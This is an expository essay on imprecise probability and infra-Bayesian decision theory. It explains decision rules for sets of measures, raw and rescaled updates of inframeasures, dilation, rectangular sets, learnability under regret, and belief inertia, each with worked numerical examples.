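Some defenders of sets of measures deny that an agent must be able to rank every pair of options. Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best under at least one measure in the set. Walley favoured a more permissive rule, maximality, which excludes an option only if another has a higher expected value under every measure. Bradley discusses both rules in a thesis that defends such sets as a model of uncertain belief.

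For the farmer, beans are best when p is below 0.4375 and rice is best when p is above that, so both are E-admissible. Maize is never best. At p = 0.4375, it is worth 13.75 and the other two are each worth 14. But neither beans nor rice beats maize at every p in the interval, so maize is maximal.

Under either rule, the farmer may plant beans or rice, but she need not regard them as equally good. If the two crops were equally good, raising the value of beans from 14 to 15 would make beans better. But rice would still be better at p = 0.75 and worse at p = 0.25, so the two remain incomparable. The lower expectations, 14 for beans and 8 for rice, do not show this incomparability.

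Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), argues that we should often accept such incomparability. He thinks that evidence hardly ever justifies exact probabilities, and that if one action is better than another under some of the measures the evidence allows and worse under others, we have no grounds for ranking the two. Many short-term decisions are unaffected, because the same option is better under all of these measures. But when a decision depends on consequences in the far future, the option that looks better can change with the measure we use.

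Critics reply that the limits of a set can be as arbitrary as an exact probability. The farmer's interval, for example, could as easily begin at 0.24 as at 0.25. This is a fair objection to exact limits, but it weakens DiGiovanni's conclusion less, because beans and rice are incomparable with either limit. A Bayesian who thinks that evidence always supports one measure disagrees with him about belief, whereas Kosoy also uses sets but disagrees with him about choice, because she ranks all options by their lower expectations.

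In 2010, Itzhak Gilboa, Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and David Schmeidler showed that adding a kind of caution to the incomplete ranking yields maximin preferences over the same set of measures. Under the incomplete ranking, f is at least as good as g only if it is so under every measure in the set. So f is at least as good as a certain payoff c exactly when c is no higher than the lower expectation of f. A cautious agent takes the certain payoff whenever f does not meet this standard, and therefore treats f as worth exactly its lower expectation.

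The incomparability can still be recovered from ψ, although not from the separate values ψ(f) and ψ(g). For a lower expectation, f is at least as good as g under every measure exactly when ψ(f − g) ≥ 0. Rice minus beans gives the pair (18, −14), whose value is −6, and beans minus rice has value −10. Both values are negative, so neither crop is at least as good as the other under every measure. An agent can therefore hold the beliefs that ψ represents without ranking its options by ψ. If it uses a permissive rule instead, it may refuse both of Elga's bets and miss a guaranteed gain.

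### What a convex hull leaves out

The argument from convex hulls looks weaker when other decision rules are considered. Suppose the farmer knows that p is either exactly 0.25 or exactly 0.75, and she can also plant lentils, worth 20 in a wet summer and 10 in a dry one. Lentils are not best at either probability, so E-admissibility excludes them. At p = 0.4375 they are worth 14.375, more than any of the first three crops, so they become E-admissible if she replaces the pair of probabilities with the whole interval. Maximality and maximin treat the pair and the interval the same.

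Even a worst-case agent can lose something by taking the hull. Suppose a coin of unknown bias is flipped twice and the flips are independent. The set contains one measure for each bias. Under an even mixture of the always-heads and always-tails measures, the two flips are certain to match. The hull therefore contains measures under which the flips are not independent.

At this stage every bet has the same worst case over the set and the hull. Now suppose the agent learns that each flip individually has probability 1/2 of landing heads. The only measure in the original set that fits is the one for a fair coin, so a bet that pays 1 if the flips differ is worth 1/2. In the hull, the mixture under which the flips always match also fits, so the bet is worth 0. The functional does not preserve the independence of the flips, which the agent needs to value the bet at 1/2.

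Advocates of convex sets argue that an agent which considers several measures possible, with no view about which is more likely, should also consider their mixtures possible. This is plausible if the measures are opinions the agent might hold, but wrong if they are possible physical chances. For example, a mixture of different biases for a coin makes its flips correlated. Someone unsure of the bias should indeed expect the second flip to resemble the first, but no coin with independent flips has the chances that the mixture assigns.

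An agent can keep the information without giving up convexity by including the coin's bias in its description of an outcome. The set of measures under which the flips are independent given the bias is convex. If the agent then learns that the bias is 1/2, only the measure for a fair coin remains, and the bet that the flips differ is worth 1/2.

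## How an inframeasure is updated on evidence

An agent that learns a coin's bias can keep the one measure that fits and discard the rest. Most evidence is less decisive, because every measure in the set gives it some probability, though some give it more than others. The agent can condition each measure on the evidence and keep all the results, which economists call full Bayesian updating, but this can lead it to abandon the plan it judged best before seeing the evidence.

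### Conditioning each measure separately

In an example from Appel and Kosoy, an agent watches a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". One of two rules decides its reward, and it has Knightian uncertainty about which. Under COPY, it receives 1 if its answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise. Under REVERSE HEADS, it receives 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

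| Answer after heads | Answer after tails | Expected reward under COPY | Expected reward under REVERSE HEADS | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The best plan is to say "tails" whatever happens. If the coin then lands heads, conditioning leaves the agent as unsure about the rule as before, because both rules gave heads a probability of 1/2. Saying "heads" earns 1 under COPY and 0 under REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" earns the opposite. Both answers have a lower expectation of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

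A small change to the rewards makes the agent break the plan. Suppose the answer "heads" earns 0.1 instead of 0 after heads under REVERSE HEADS. Always saying "tails" is still the best plan and guarantees 0.5. But after seeing heads, the agent says "heads", because that answer is now worth 0.1 and "tails" is worth 0. After seeing tails, it says "tails". These two answers together guarantee only 0.3, so an agent that foresees this will give up as much as 0.2 in reward to answer without seeing the coin. Elga complained of this kind of behaviour in his errata.

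Some economists would drop the measures that predicted the evidence badly. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only those that gave the evidence the highest probability. Kovach (2021) objects that this selects too harshly, and that full Bayesian updating lets the agent infer nothing about its measures. He proposes a threshold between the two. *Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (2019) suggests that an agent may disregard measures under which the evidence was a surprise. This seems sensible if one measure gave the evidence a probability of 0.5 and another 0.01. But these rules can't choose between COPY and REVERSE HEADS, because both gave the evidence the same probability.

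### Keeping the utility from tails

The agent's plan depended on what it would earn after tails, and conditioning discards this information. If the agent says "tails" after tails, this contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to its expected reward under COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. If it keeps these two amounts after seeing heads, saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 under COPY and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS, so its lower value is 0.25. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 under COPY and 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 under REVERSE HEADS, so its lower value is 0.5. These lower values equal the values the two plans had before the toss.

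Appel and Kosoy's update applies this idea to any inframeasure. Let L be the function that equals 1 where the observed event happened and 0 elsewhere, and let g be the off-event utility, which scores the outcomes that the observation has ruled out. The raw update of ψ gives a utility function f the value

ψ(Lf + (1 − L)g).

The raw update evaluates a payoff f on the event by filling in the ruled-out outcomes with g and applying the original functional ψ to the result. If g is what the agent's plan would have earned on those outcomes, the raw update is dynamically consistent. Two plans that agree outside the event differ only in f, and the raw update gives each f the value that ψ gave the whole plan, so the agent ranks the plans as it did before. The agent also never needs to give up utility to avoid free information, since ignoring the information is one of its possible plans.

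On the set of a-measures, the raw update replaces each pair (m, b) with

(Lm, b + m((1 − L)g)),

where Lm is the part of m inside the event. The measure loses its mass outside the event, and the constant gains the utility that this mass would have earned. After heads, with x and y for the rewards under COPY and REVERSE HEADS, the agent's functional is

min(0.5x + 0.5, 0.5y + 0.25).

No credal set gives this functional, since its masses are 0.5 and its constants are positive.

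The formula also covers evidence that is only more likely in some outcomes than in others. L(x) is then the probability, from 0 to 1, that outcome x would produce the observation. Suppose a sensor gives a signal with probability 0.9 when a ball is red and 0.2 when it is black. L is then 0.9 for red and 0.2 for black, so updating on the signal converts a tenth of the red mass and four fifths of the black mass into constants.

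An agent that receives evidence in pieces gets the same result as one that receives it all at once, provided the off-event utility stays the same. Updating first on L and then on L′ gives

ψ(L(L′f + (1 − L′)g) + (1 − L)g) = ψ(LL′f + (1 − LL′)g),

which is a single update on both pieces, and their order makes no difference.

### Rescaling the result

Ordinary conditioning has a further step, which divides by the probability of the event so that the total is 1 again. For an inframeasure, the corresponding step rescales the raw update to full normalisation:

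(ψ(Lf + (1 − L)g) − ψ((1 − L)g)) / (ψ(L + (1 − L)g) − ψ((1 − L)g)).

For a single probability measure μ, this is Bayesian conditioning. By linearity, μ(Lf + (1 − L)g) = μ(Lf) + μ((1 − L)g). The last term is the value at f = 0, so subtracting it leaves μ(Lf) as the numerator. Setting f = 1 shows that the denominator is μ(L). The result, μ(Lf)/μ(L), is the conditional expectation of f and does not depend on g. With several measures, the result usually does depend on g, because g adds different amounts to different measures and so can change which of them is worst.

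In the coin example, the updated values of 0 and 1 are 0.25 and 0.75, so rescaling gives min(x + 0.5, y). The answer "heads" now has value 0 and "tails" has value 0.5. These values differ from those of the raw update, but their order is the same.

The denominator plays the role of the event's probability, but it measures how much is at stake within the event, given what the agent would get outside it. For a credal set, it is the event's lowest probability if g is 0 everywhere and its highest probability if g is 1 everywhere. If the denominator is 0, rescaling fails. For a Bayesian this happens only when the event has probability 0, but it can happen to an agent with several measures even if all but one of them give the event a high probability. If the remaining measure gives the event probability 0 and assigns an expected utility of 0 to what happens outside it, the minimum is 0 for every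 f between 0 and 1, and the agent has no preferences left.

Rescaling everything together doesn't change an agent's choices, but rescaling parts separately can. Suppose a traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver who is good at predicting people will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him there. Dying is worth 0, reaching the city and paying is worth 0.4, and reaching it without paying is worth 0.5. If her policy is to pay, she survives with probability 0.99, and otherwise with probability 0.01. Once she is in the city, a raw update with off-event utility 0 gives paying the value 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and not paying the value 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If she rescales each value separately, she gets 0.4 and 0.5, and decides not to pay. Decision theorists disagree about whether she should pay at that point, but only the raw update agrees with the policy she would have chosen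 in the desert.

### Why the definition caps the constant and lets ψ(0) exceed 0

The choice between raw and rescaled updates explains two of the conditions on an inframeasure. Suppose a ball is red, black or some other colour. Under the first of two hypotheses, the ball is certainly black. Under the second, it is equally likely to be red or some other colour. The agent learns that the ball is red or black. Let x be the utility of red and y the utility of black.

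With off-event utility 1, the raw update is min(y, 0.5x + 0.5). This is not the lower expectation of any credal set, because doubling (0, 0.5) to (0, 1) leaves the value at 0.5, whereas a lower expectation would double. An agent that begins with an ordinary credal set can therefore end up, after one observation, with beliefs that no credal set represents.

With off-event utility 0, the raw update is min(y, 0.5x). Its value at (1, 1) is 0.5, so it is not fully normalised. Rescaling doubles it to min(x, 2y), which is fully normalised but has a Lipschitz constant of 2. For a credal set with off-event utility 0, the Lipschitz constant after rescaling is the event's highest probability divided by its lowest. Ten independent observations that each have probability 0.8 under one hypothesis and 0.4 under another would raise the constant to 1,024.

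The raw update never has this problem. If f and f′ differ by at most d, then so do Lf + (1 − L)g and Lf′ + (1 − L)g, so a 1-Lipschitz functional stays 1-Lipschitz. The update also preserves concavity and monotonicity. If g is never negative, the updated functional's value at 0 is at least ψ(0), but it can be positive, as with the 0.25 after heads. Raw updates therefore need a definition that requires only ψ(0) ≥ 0.

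### Which hypotheses count after the update

The choice of off-event utility also determines how much the agent listens to each hypothesis. Several rules give different values in the three-colour example.

| Rule after "not another colour" | Functional | 1 on black | 0.3 on either colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| condition each measure | min(x, y) | 0 | 0.3 |
| raw update, off-event utility 0 | min(0.5x, y) | 0 | 0.15 |
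| raw update, off-event utility 1 | min(0.5x + 0.5, y) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| maximum likelihood | y | 1 | 0.3 |

The evidence has probability 1 if the ball is black and 1/2 under the other hypothesis, so it supports black. An agent with off-event utility 1 therefore bets on black. With off-event utility 0, the agent takes the safe 0.3, as it would after conditioning each measure.

Appel explained the pattern in 2021 with two measures that give the observed event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Let E₁ and E₂ be the respective expected values of f given the event, with utilities between 0 and 1. If the off-event utility is 0, the agent compares 0.2E₁ with 0.8E₂. The first measure, which predicted the event poorly, is the worst case unless E₁ is more than four times E₂, so it usually determines the agent's choices. Appel considered this clearly wrong. If the off-event utility is 1, the agent compares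 0.2E₁ + 0.8 with 0.8E₂ + 0.2. The first sum is at least 0.8, so the second measure, which predicted the event well, is the worst case whenever E₂ is below 0.75.

An off-event utility of 1 has another justification. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the agent keeps the outcomes that fit its observation but replaces every other outcome with a contradiction, the functional that is always 1. The result is exactly the raw update with g = 1. If utilities have no upper limit, a contradiction is worth +∞, and the same procedure removes every hypothesis that gave the ruled-out outcomes any probability. In the three-colour example this leaves only the black hypothesis, as maximum likelihood does, but the procedure would also remove a hypothesis that gave the evidence a probability of 0.999.

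In 1993, Gilboa and Schmeidler studied a related model of preferences, Choquet expected utility, and updating rules that fill in the unrealised outcomes with a fixed payoff. They found that the updated preferences fit the same model only if that payoff is one of these extremes, the best or the worst possible. Appel and Kosoy allow any off-event utility because inframeasures form a larger class, and a raw update of an inframeasure is always another inframeasure.

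### When the evidence is the agent's own action

When an agent updates on an observation about the world, Appel advises using the utility it would have received in the other cases, because dynamic consistency depends on this. When the agent considers one of its own actions, Appel advises using 1 as the utility in the other cases, since the agent does not care what would have happened if it had acted otherwise.

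The cosmic ray problem shows why a separate rule is needed. An agent receives 0.5 for going right and 0.4 for going left, but a cosmic ray may flip its decision and damage it, in which case it receives 0. The agent is 99.9% sure that it will go left, and believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray struck. Conditioning on going right therefore gives that action a value of 0, so the agent goes left, which confirms its belief.

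The raw update with off-event utility 1 reverses this. Going left has the value 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006, and going right has the value 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999. The agent goes right, but for a bad reason, since the high value of going right comes from the low probability of doing so. By the same reasoning, an agent might launch nuclear weapons because it was confident that it would not.

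Appel's remedy is to give the agent Knightian uncertainty about its own action. Under one measure the agent intends to go left, under the other it intends to go right, and under both a cosmic ray flips the decision with probability 0.001. The value of going left is then min(0.4006, 0.999) = 0.4006, and the value of going right is min(0.999, 0.5005) = 0.5005. The agent goes right because the outcome is better, not because the action is improbable. An action's improbability raises its value only if the action is improbable under every measure in the set. The constant 1 is therefore safe for actions only when the agent has set up its beliefs in this way.

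### Bayes' theorem for a prior over infradistributions

An agent may have a prior over several infradistributions ψ₁, ψ₂, … with weights ζ₁, ζ₂, …. Let Pᵢ be the denominator in the rescaled update of ψᵢ, which measures what is at stake in the event according to that hypothesis. The analogue of Bayes' theorem says that the rescaled update of the mixture is the mixture of the rescaled updates, with new weights

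ζᵢPᵢ / (ζ₁P₁ + ζ₂P₂ + …).

The proof rearranges the definition. The raw update of ψᵢ equals ψᵢ((1 − L)g) plus Pᵢ times its rescaled update, and the raw update of the mixture is the ζ-weighted average of these sums. Subtracting the mixture's raw update at 0 removes the ψᵢ((1 − L)g) terms. Dividing by the value that remains at 1, which is the sum of ζᵢPᵢ, gives the result.

If every hypothesis is a single probability measure, Pᵢ is the event's probability under hypothesis i, and the rule is the usual Bayes' theorem. For other hypotheses, the new weights depend on the off-event utility g. Suppose the event's probability is between 0.2 and 0.4 under one hypothesis and between 0.6 and 0.9 under another, and the two have equal prior weight. If g is 0, the new weights are in the ratio of the lower bounds, 0.2 to 0.6, so the second hypothesis gets 0.75. If g is 1, they are in the ratio of the upper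 bounds, 0.4 to 0.9, and the second hypothesis gets about 0.69.

The difference can be much larger for vague hypotheses. Suppose an agent gives weight 0.9 to the hypothesis that a coin is fair and 0.1 to complete ignorance about its flips. After ten flips, it can take a guaranteed 0.4 or bet on heads at the next flip, with a prize of 1. Before any flips, the bet is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45, more than the guaranteed 0.4. The fair-coin hypothesis gives any particular sequence of ten flips a probability of 1/1,024. Complete ignorance includes a measure that predicted the sequence with certainty, so with off-event utility 1 its factor Pᵢ is 1. After the update, complete ignorance has over 99% of the weight, and the agent refuses the bet whatever the ten flips were.

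The actual off-event utility avoids this. If the agent plans to bet after every other sequence too, the worst case under complete ignorance is that some other sequence occurs and the bet loses. The complete-ignorance hypothesis then gives every option after the observed sequence the value 0, so its factor is 0 and it no longer affects the decision. The agent therefore bets as planned. Appel and Kosoy regard this as a useful feature of the theorem, since if the agent's actions no longer matter under one hypothesis, the decision depends only on the others. The example also shows why an off-event utility of 1 is a poor choice for ordinary observations, even though it favours measures that predicted the evidence well.

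### Dilation

Conditioning a set of measures can make an agent less certain about an event whatever it learns, an effect called dilation. Suppose a fair coin is independent of tomorrow's rain, whose probability q may be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who knows both outcomes tells the agent only whether they match, where heads matches rain and tails matches no rain. The probability of a match is q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2, whatever q is. The probability of heads is (q/2)/(1/2) = q given a match and 1 − q given a mismatch. Either message therefore widens the agent's probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1.

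Suppose the agent can take a guaranteed 0.4 or a bet that pays 1 on heads. Before the message, the bet is worth 0.5, so the agent prefers it. If the agent conditions each measure, the bet is worth 0 after either message, so it always takes the 0.4. It would therefore pay up to 0.1 to decide without hearing the message, although it knows in advance how it will respond.

An agent that keeps its off-event utility does better. Its best plan is to bet after either message. After a match, every option's value therefore includes (1 − q)/2 from the bet it would have made after a mismatch. The bet is worth q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 0.5 whatever q is, because a lower q reduces the bet's payoff after a match and raises it after a mismatch by the same amount. The certain 0.4 is worth 0.2 + (1 − q)/2, which is only 0.2 in the worst case, q = 1, so the agent bets.

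The probabilities still dilate under the raw update, since the measures assign heads anything from none to all of their mass, but the agent keeps to its plan. With a constant off-event utility, the agent abandons it. A match has probability 1/2 under every measure, so an off-event utility of 1 adds 0.5 to every option under every measure, and the agent again takes the certain 0.4.

The opposite effect, contraction, can also occur, in which an interval shrinks whatever the agent learns. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) examines several updating rules for imprecise probabilities and concludes that people should apply them with care.

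### Rectangular sets

Economists had found other ways of reconciling later choices with earlier plans. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, kept full Bayesian updating and restricted the set of measures instead. They require the set to be rectangular, meaning that if the agent takes the probabilities of the possible observations from one measure in the set, and the conditional probabilities after each observation from any others, the combined measure is also in the set. They prove that Gilboa–Schmeidler preferences that depend, after each observation, only on what can still happen are dynamically consistent exactly when the set is rectangular and the agent conditions every measure in it.

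The set with COPY and REVERSE HEADS isn't rectangular. To make it rectangular, the agent must also consider measures in which COPY applies after heads and REVERSE HEADS after tails, or the other way round. Always saying "tails" then earns 0 after heads and 0.5 after tails in the worst case, so it guarantees 0.25 instead of 0.5. Saying "heads" after heads and "tails" after tails also guarantees 0.25. Conditioning made the agent indifferent after heads, and now it is indifferent beforehand too. The agent is consistent because it no longer assumes that a single rule applies to both results, although it knew this before.

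Rectangular sets are convenient for modelling because, as Epstein and Schneider show, any choice of beliefs about the next step at each point chains together into exactly one rectangular set. This construction is the semidirect product in the special case of credal sets, and it has the same limitation, because some joint beliefs don't split into stages.

The restriction can also conflict with what the agent knows. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) describes an urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and 80 are red or yellow. The probability of drawing red lies between 1/4 and 5/12. The agent learns whether the drawn ball is yellow and then chooses whether to bet on black or red. A yellow ball pays nothing in one version of the choice and 1 in the other.

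| The bet pays 1 on | Lower expectation before | After "not yellow", conditioning each measure |
|---|---|---|
| black | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| red | 1/4 | 3/7 |
| black or yellow | 7/12 | 4/9 |
| red or yellow | 2/3 | 3/7 |

Before the observation, the agent prefers black if yellow pays nothing and red if yellow pays 1, as in Ellsberg's experiment. After conditioning, it prefers black in both cases, so if yellow pays 1, it abandons its plan to choose red.

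The smallest rectangular set that contains all these measures allows any probability of yellow from 1/4 to 5/12 and, given that the ball isn't yellow, any probability of black from 4/9 to 4/7. The overall probability of black can then be anywhere from 7/27 to 3/7, or roughly 31 to 51 black balls, even though the agent knows that there are 40. With this set the agent also prefers black or yellow, at 7/12, to red or yellow, at 4/7, so it no longer shows the Ellsberg pattern. *Dynamically consistent preferences under imprecise probabilistic information* accepts this consequence and lets agents use measures outside the information they have been given. Epstein and Schneider say that dynamic consistency may be limiting, although they think it is intuitive in a wide range of situations.

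### Updating that depends on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set and condition only some of its measures, chosen according to the agent's plan and the other available options. If yellow pays nothing, the agent planned to bet on black, so it keeps measures that give black a probability of at least 1/2 given that the ball isn't yellow. If yellow pays 1, it planned to bet on red, so it keeps those that give black a conditional probability of at most 1/2. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that rules of this type exist for every such set of measures and every event that has positive probability under all of them.

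In this example, the agent could keep only the measure that gives each colour 1/2 and use it in both cases. That becomes impossible with a third bet, which pays 19/36 if the colour is black or red and the same as the other bets if it is yellow. The agent's original plans stay optimal, but after the observation it must give black a probability of at least 19/36 in the first case and at most 17/36 in the second, which no single measure can do.

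Their rules guarantee only that the chosen plan remains best. One might also want the update to preserve the agent's ranking of other options that agree outside the event. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule can guarantee this if the result must be a credal set on the event. Suppose the event is "black or red", and consider bets that pay a on black, b on red and 1 on yellow, where a and b are nonnegative and 4a + 3b is at most 29. Before the update, (5, 3, 1) is among the best of these bets. After it, the worst case for any bet with a ≥ b is the lowest probability β that the credal set assigns to black. The bet (5, 3, 1) stays at least as good as (17/4, 4, 1) only if β ≥ 4/7, and at least as good as (23/4, 2, 1) only if β ≤ 4/7, so β must be 4/7. But the agent then strictly prefers (27/4, 0, 1) to (4, 3, 1), although it was indifferent between them before the update.

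The raw update, with off-event utility 1 for yellow, gives (a, b) the value

min(a/3 + b/4 + 5/12, a/3 + 5b/12 + 1/4).

This preserves the whole ranking, including the indifference, because the values are the ones the agent started with. The two expressions cross at b = 1, where red pays as much as yellow and the worst-case number of red balls changes. The lower expectation of a credal set on black and red can change its worst case only where a = b, so it can't reproduce this ranking. An inframeasure can, because its constants move the crossing point to b = 1. Hanany and Klibanoff's impossibility result is therefore a good argument for extending credal sets to inframeasures, at least for an agent that wants its later preferences to agree fully with its earlier ones.

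### Should a belief depend on utilities?

One objection to this method is that beliefs should depend on evidence, not on what the agent wants or would have done. Suppose two agents have the same credal set over COPY and REVERSE HEADS, and both see heads. The first would have said "tails" after tails, so its functional is now min(0.5x + 0.5, 0.5y + 0.25). The second would have said "heads" after tails, so its functional is min(0.5x, 0.5y + 0.25). The first agent now says "tails", which is worth 0.5 to it, while "heads" is worth 0.25. The second says "heads", which is worth 0.25 to it, while "tails" is worth 0. The agents have the same information about the coin and the rule, and the same rewards are still open to them, but they give opposite answers because they would have acted differently if the coin had landed tails.

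This objection does not apply to the original functional, which contains no off-event utility. The agent can keep that functional and a record of its observations, and calculate the raw update whenever it has to choose. The update then summarises a belief, the evidence and a plan, so calling it a belief is misleading. An agent that wants to tell someone else how probable rain is can still condition each of its original measures and report the range of resulting probabilities.

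This dependence is not unique to inframeasures. Hanany and Klibanoff's updated sets also depend on the plan and on the available options. They follow Mark Machina in arguing that this is natural once an agent's preferences in one event depend on its payoffs in another. Ellsberg's choices reflect such preferences even before any evidence arrives. Epstein and Schneider avoid dependence on the plan and the available options, but their agents can't make Ellsberg's choices in the urn example.

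Updating correctly is still difficult in practice, because the agent has to know what it would have earned under every measure in all the cases that didn't happen. After many observations, those cases include almost everything it once considered possible. If the agent has forgotten its plan or replaces these values with a convenient constant, the proof of dynamic consistency no longer applies, as the dilation example showed.

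Bookkeeping can't answer the whole objection. The guarantee of 0.5 for always saying "tails" is an average over both results of the toss. Once the coin has landed heads, that answer may earn nothing, and the 0.5 that COPY would have contributed after tails is no longer available. An agent that thinks only the remaining possibilities matter has no reason to count that 0.5, but one that evaluates whole plans will count it, because a policy of ignoring such utility leads to worse guarantees from the start. The raw update is right for an agent that evaluates whole plans, but that doesn't mean every agent has to evaluate them.

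## Whether beliefs of this kind can be learned

An agent that evaluates whole plans decides in advance how it will respond to evidence, but this doesn't ensure that its results improve as evidence comes in. A Bayesian agent learns if its results approach those it would get if it knew the true environment. An agent with imprecise hypotheses can't expect that much, because even a true hypothesis leaves part of the environment unspecified. It can hope to approach the best result that a true hypothesis lets it guarantee.

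### Regret under an imprecise hypothesis

Suppose an agent alternates forever between acting and observing the result. A policy fixes the agent's next action after every possible history. An environment fixes the probabilities of the next observation after every history and action, so a policy and an environment together determine one probability measure on infinite histories.

An imprecise hypothesis is a set of environments. It assigns each policy the smallest credal set that contains all the measures these environments produce with that policy. The value of a policy under the hypothesis is the lower expectation of the agent's utility over this credal set. The policy's regret is the highest value any policy has under the hypothesis minus its own value.

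The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each round, and its utility is a weighted average of these rewards. Round t, counting from 0, has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ for some γ below 1. As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes more patient and the utility lost through early mistakes shrinks towards 0. A class of hypotheses is learnable if we can choose one policy for each γ so that, under every hypothesis in the class, the regret tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. The choice of policy cannot depend on which hypothesis is true.

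Suppose the agent guesses each bit of the half-known sequence before seeing it and receives 1 for a correct guess. One hypothesis is that all even-numbered bits are 0, and another is that they are all 1. Neither constrains the odd-numbered bits. The agent can learn this class by guessing 0 for the second bit and then repeating the second bit's observed value at every later even position. It makes at most one wrong guess at the even positions, and the lost reward is negligible if γ is close to 1.

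The guaranteed average is then about 1/2, since for any fixed policy there is a sequence that makes every guess at an odd position wrong. As in the game against Omega, tossing a coin helps only if the environment can't predict it. The theory therefore treats the toss as another observation, and each hypothesis has to specify what information the environment may have about it.

Suppose every even bit is 0 and every odd bit is 1. An agent that always guesses 0 is right half the time, although it could be right every time. Its regret is still about 0 under the hypothesis that the even bits are 0, because that hypothesis guarantees no more than 1/2. If the class also contains the more specific hypothesis that the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are 1, an agent that learns the class must approach an average of 1. Both hypotheses are true of this sequence, and the agent approaches the better guarantee.

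Some classes of hypotheses are not learnable. Suppose the agent must walk through one of two doors in the first round and can never come back. Under one hypothesis, every round behind the left door gives a reward of 1 and every round behind the right door gives 0. Under the other, the rewards are swapped. Whichever door a policy picks, its regret is close to 1 under one of the hypotheses, and giving more weight to later rounds doesn't reduce it.

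### Why an optimal policy learns

Suppose a countable class H₁, H₂, … is learnable, and a prior gives each Hᵢ a positive weight ζᵢ. Appel and Kosoy proved in 2020 that any policies optimal for this prior learn the class. Their three-step proof uses the regret Rᵢ(π) of policy π under Hᵢ.

1. An optimal policy maximises the weighted average of its values under the hypotheses. The best possible value under each hypothesis doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so the optimal policy also minimises the average regret, Σ ζᵢRᵢ(π).
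2. Because the class is learnable, there are policies whose regret tends to 0 under every hypothesis. Their average regret tends to 0 as well. For any ε > 0, finitely many hypotheses carry all but ε of the weight, and their regrets vanish as γ tends to 1. The remaining hypotheses add at most ε, since no regret exceeds 1.
3. The optimal policy's average regret is no larger, so it also tends to 0. Since ζᵢRᵢ(π) is at most the average regret, Rᵢ(π) is at most the average regret divided by ζᵢ, which tends to 0 too.

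The proof requires only a value between 0 and 1 for each policy under each hypothesis, not a credal set, so it also covers hypotheses that assign infradistributions. It doesn't show which classes are learnable or how quickly the regret falls. The last step gives a rough idea of the effect of a low weight, since the regret under a hypothesis of weight 0.01 may be up to 100 times the average.

### Belief inertia

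A well-known objection to sets of measures is that an agent which starts with a large enough set never learns anything, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose the agent's credal set contains every measure on the sequences of bits. After it has seen a thousand even-numbered bits, all 0, the set still contains measures under which the next even-numbered bit will be 1. If the agent conditions every measure on what it has seen, its lower probability for another 0 is still zero.

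Much smaller sets have the same problem. One example is a set that contains, for every positive *a* and *b*, a Bayesian who treats a coin as if they had already seen *a* heads and *b* tails. After 1,000 heads in a row, each Bayesian gives heads on the next toss a probability of (*a* + 1,000)/(*a* + *b* + 1,000). With *a* = 1 and *b* = 999,000, this is only about 0.001. Whatever the data, the set's probabilities for heads on the next toss cover every value between 0 and 1.

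An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid this like the doctor with the drug trial, by giving separate hypotheses their own weights. Suppose at each even position it can either take a guaranteed 0.4 or bet that the bit is 0 and receive 1 if it is. It gives weight 0.99 to complete ignorance and 0.01 to the hypothesis that every even bit is 0. If it merged the two into one credal set, the result would just be complete ignorance, which already includes the second hypothesis, and the agent would take the 0.4 every time.

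With a prior, the agent can compare always taking the certain payment of 0.4 with betting until it first loses and taking the payment from then on. For simplicity, suppose there are N bets and all count equally. Under complete ignorance, the worst case for the betting policy is an immediate loss, so it guarantees 0.4N − 0.4, which is only 0.4 less than always taking the payment. Under the other hypothesis, it earns N, which is 0.6N more. Weighted by the prior, the gain is 0.01 × 0.6N and the loss is 0.99 × 0.4, so trying the bet is better if N is more than 66. A patient agent therefore experiments even though almost all of its prior weight is on complete ignorance.

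This is a good reply to the objection, but it depends on the agent having at least one true hypothesis that is informative enough to be worth learning. The hypothesis of complete ignorance is always true, but an agent with no other hypothesis can satisfy its guarantee without learning anything. Requiring an informative true hypothesis is still an assumption about the world, though a much weaker one than requiring the exact environment to be on the list.

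### Why the prior may be precise

It may seem odd for an agent to assign exact weights to its hypotheses when it won't assign a probability to the next bit. If it doesn't trust a single measure over outcomes, it is unclear why it should trust one over hypotheses.

Kosoy has given several answers. One is that the weights are optional. Learning theorists also study worst-case regret, which they try to bound under every hypothesis in the class, and her papers with regret bounds do this without a prior. An agent could also have Knightian uncertainty about the weights, and she notes that the resulting notion of regret includes average and worst-case regret as special cases.

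This only helps if the agent considers regret, not just the guaranteed value. Suppose no policy guarantees more than 0.1 under one hypothesis, while a good policy guarantees 0.9 under another. An agent that maximises the smaller of the two values can reach its maximum of 0.1 without doing well under the second hypothesis, so belief inertia returns. If the agent instead minimises the larger regret, a policy that guarantees only 0.1 under the second hypothesis has a regret of 0.8 there, so the agent has a reason to do better.

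The agent could also derive its weights from an ordinary prior that favours simple hypotheses. Most of these hypotheses are too complicated to compute with, so the agent would replace each one with a tractable imprecise hypothesis that includes it, and transfer the weight to the replacement. Kosoy expects that even when the truth is missing from the agent's list, the list will probably contain an informative hypothesis that the truth satisfies. Her argument makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

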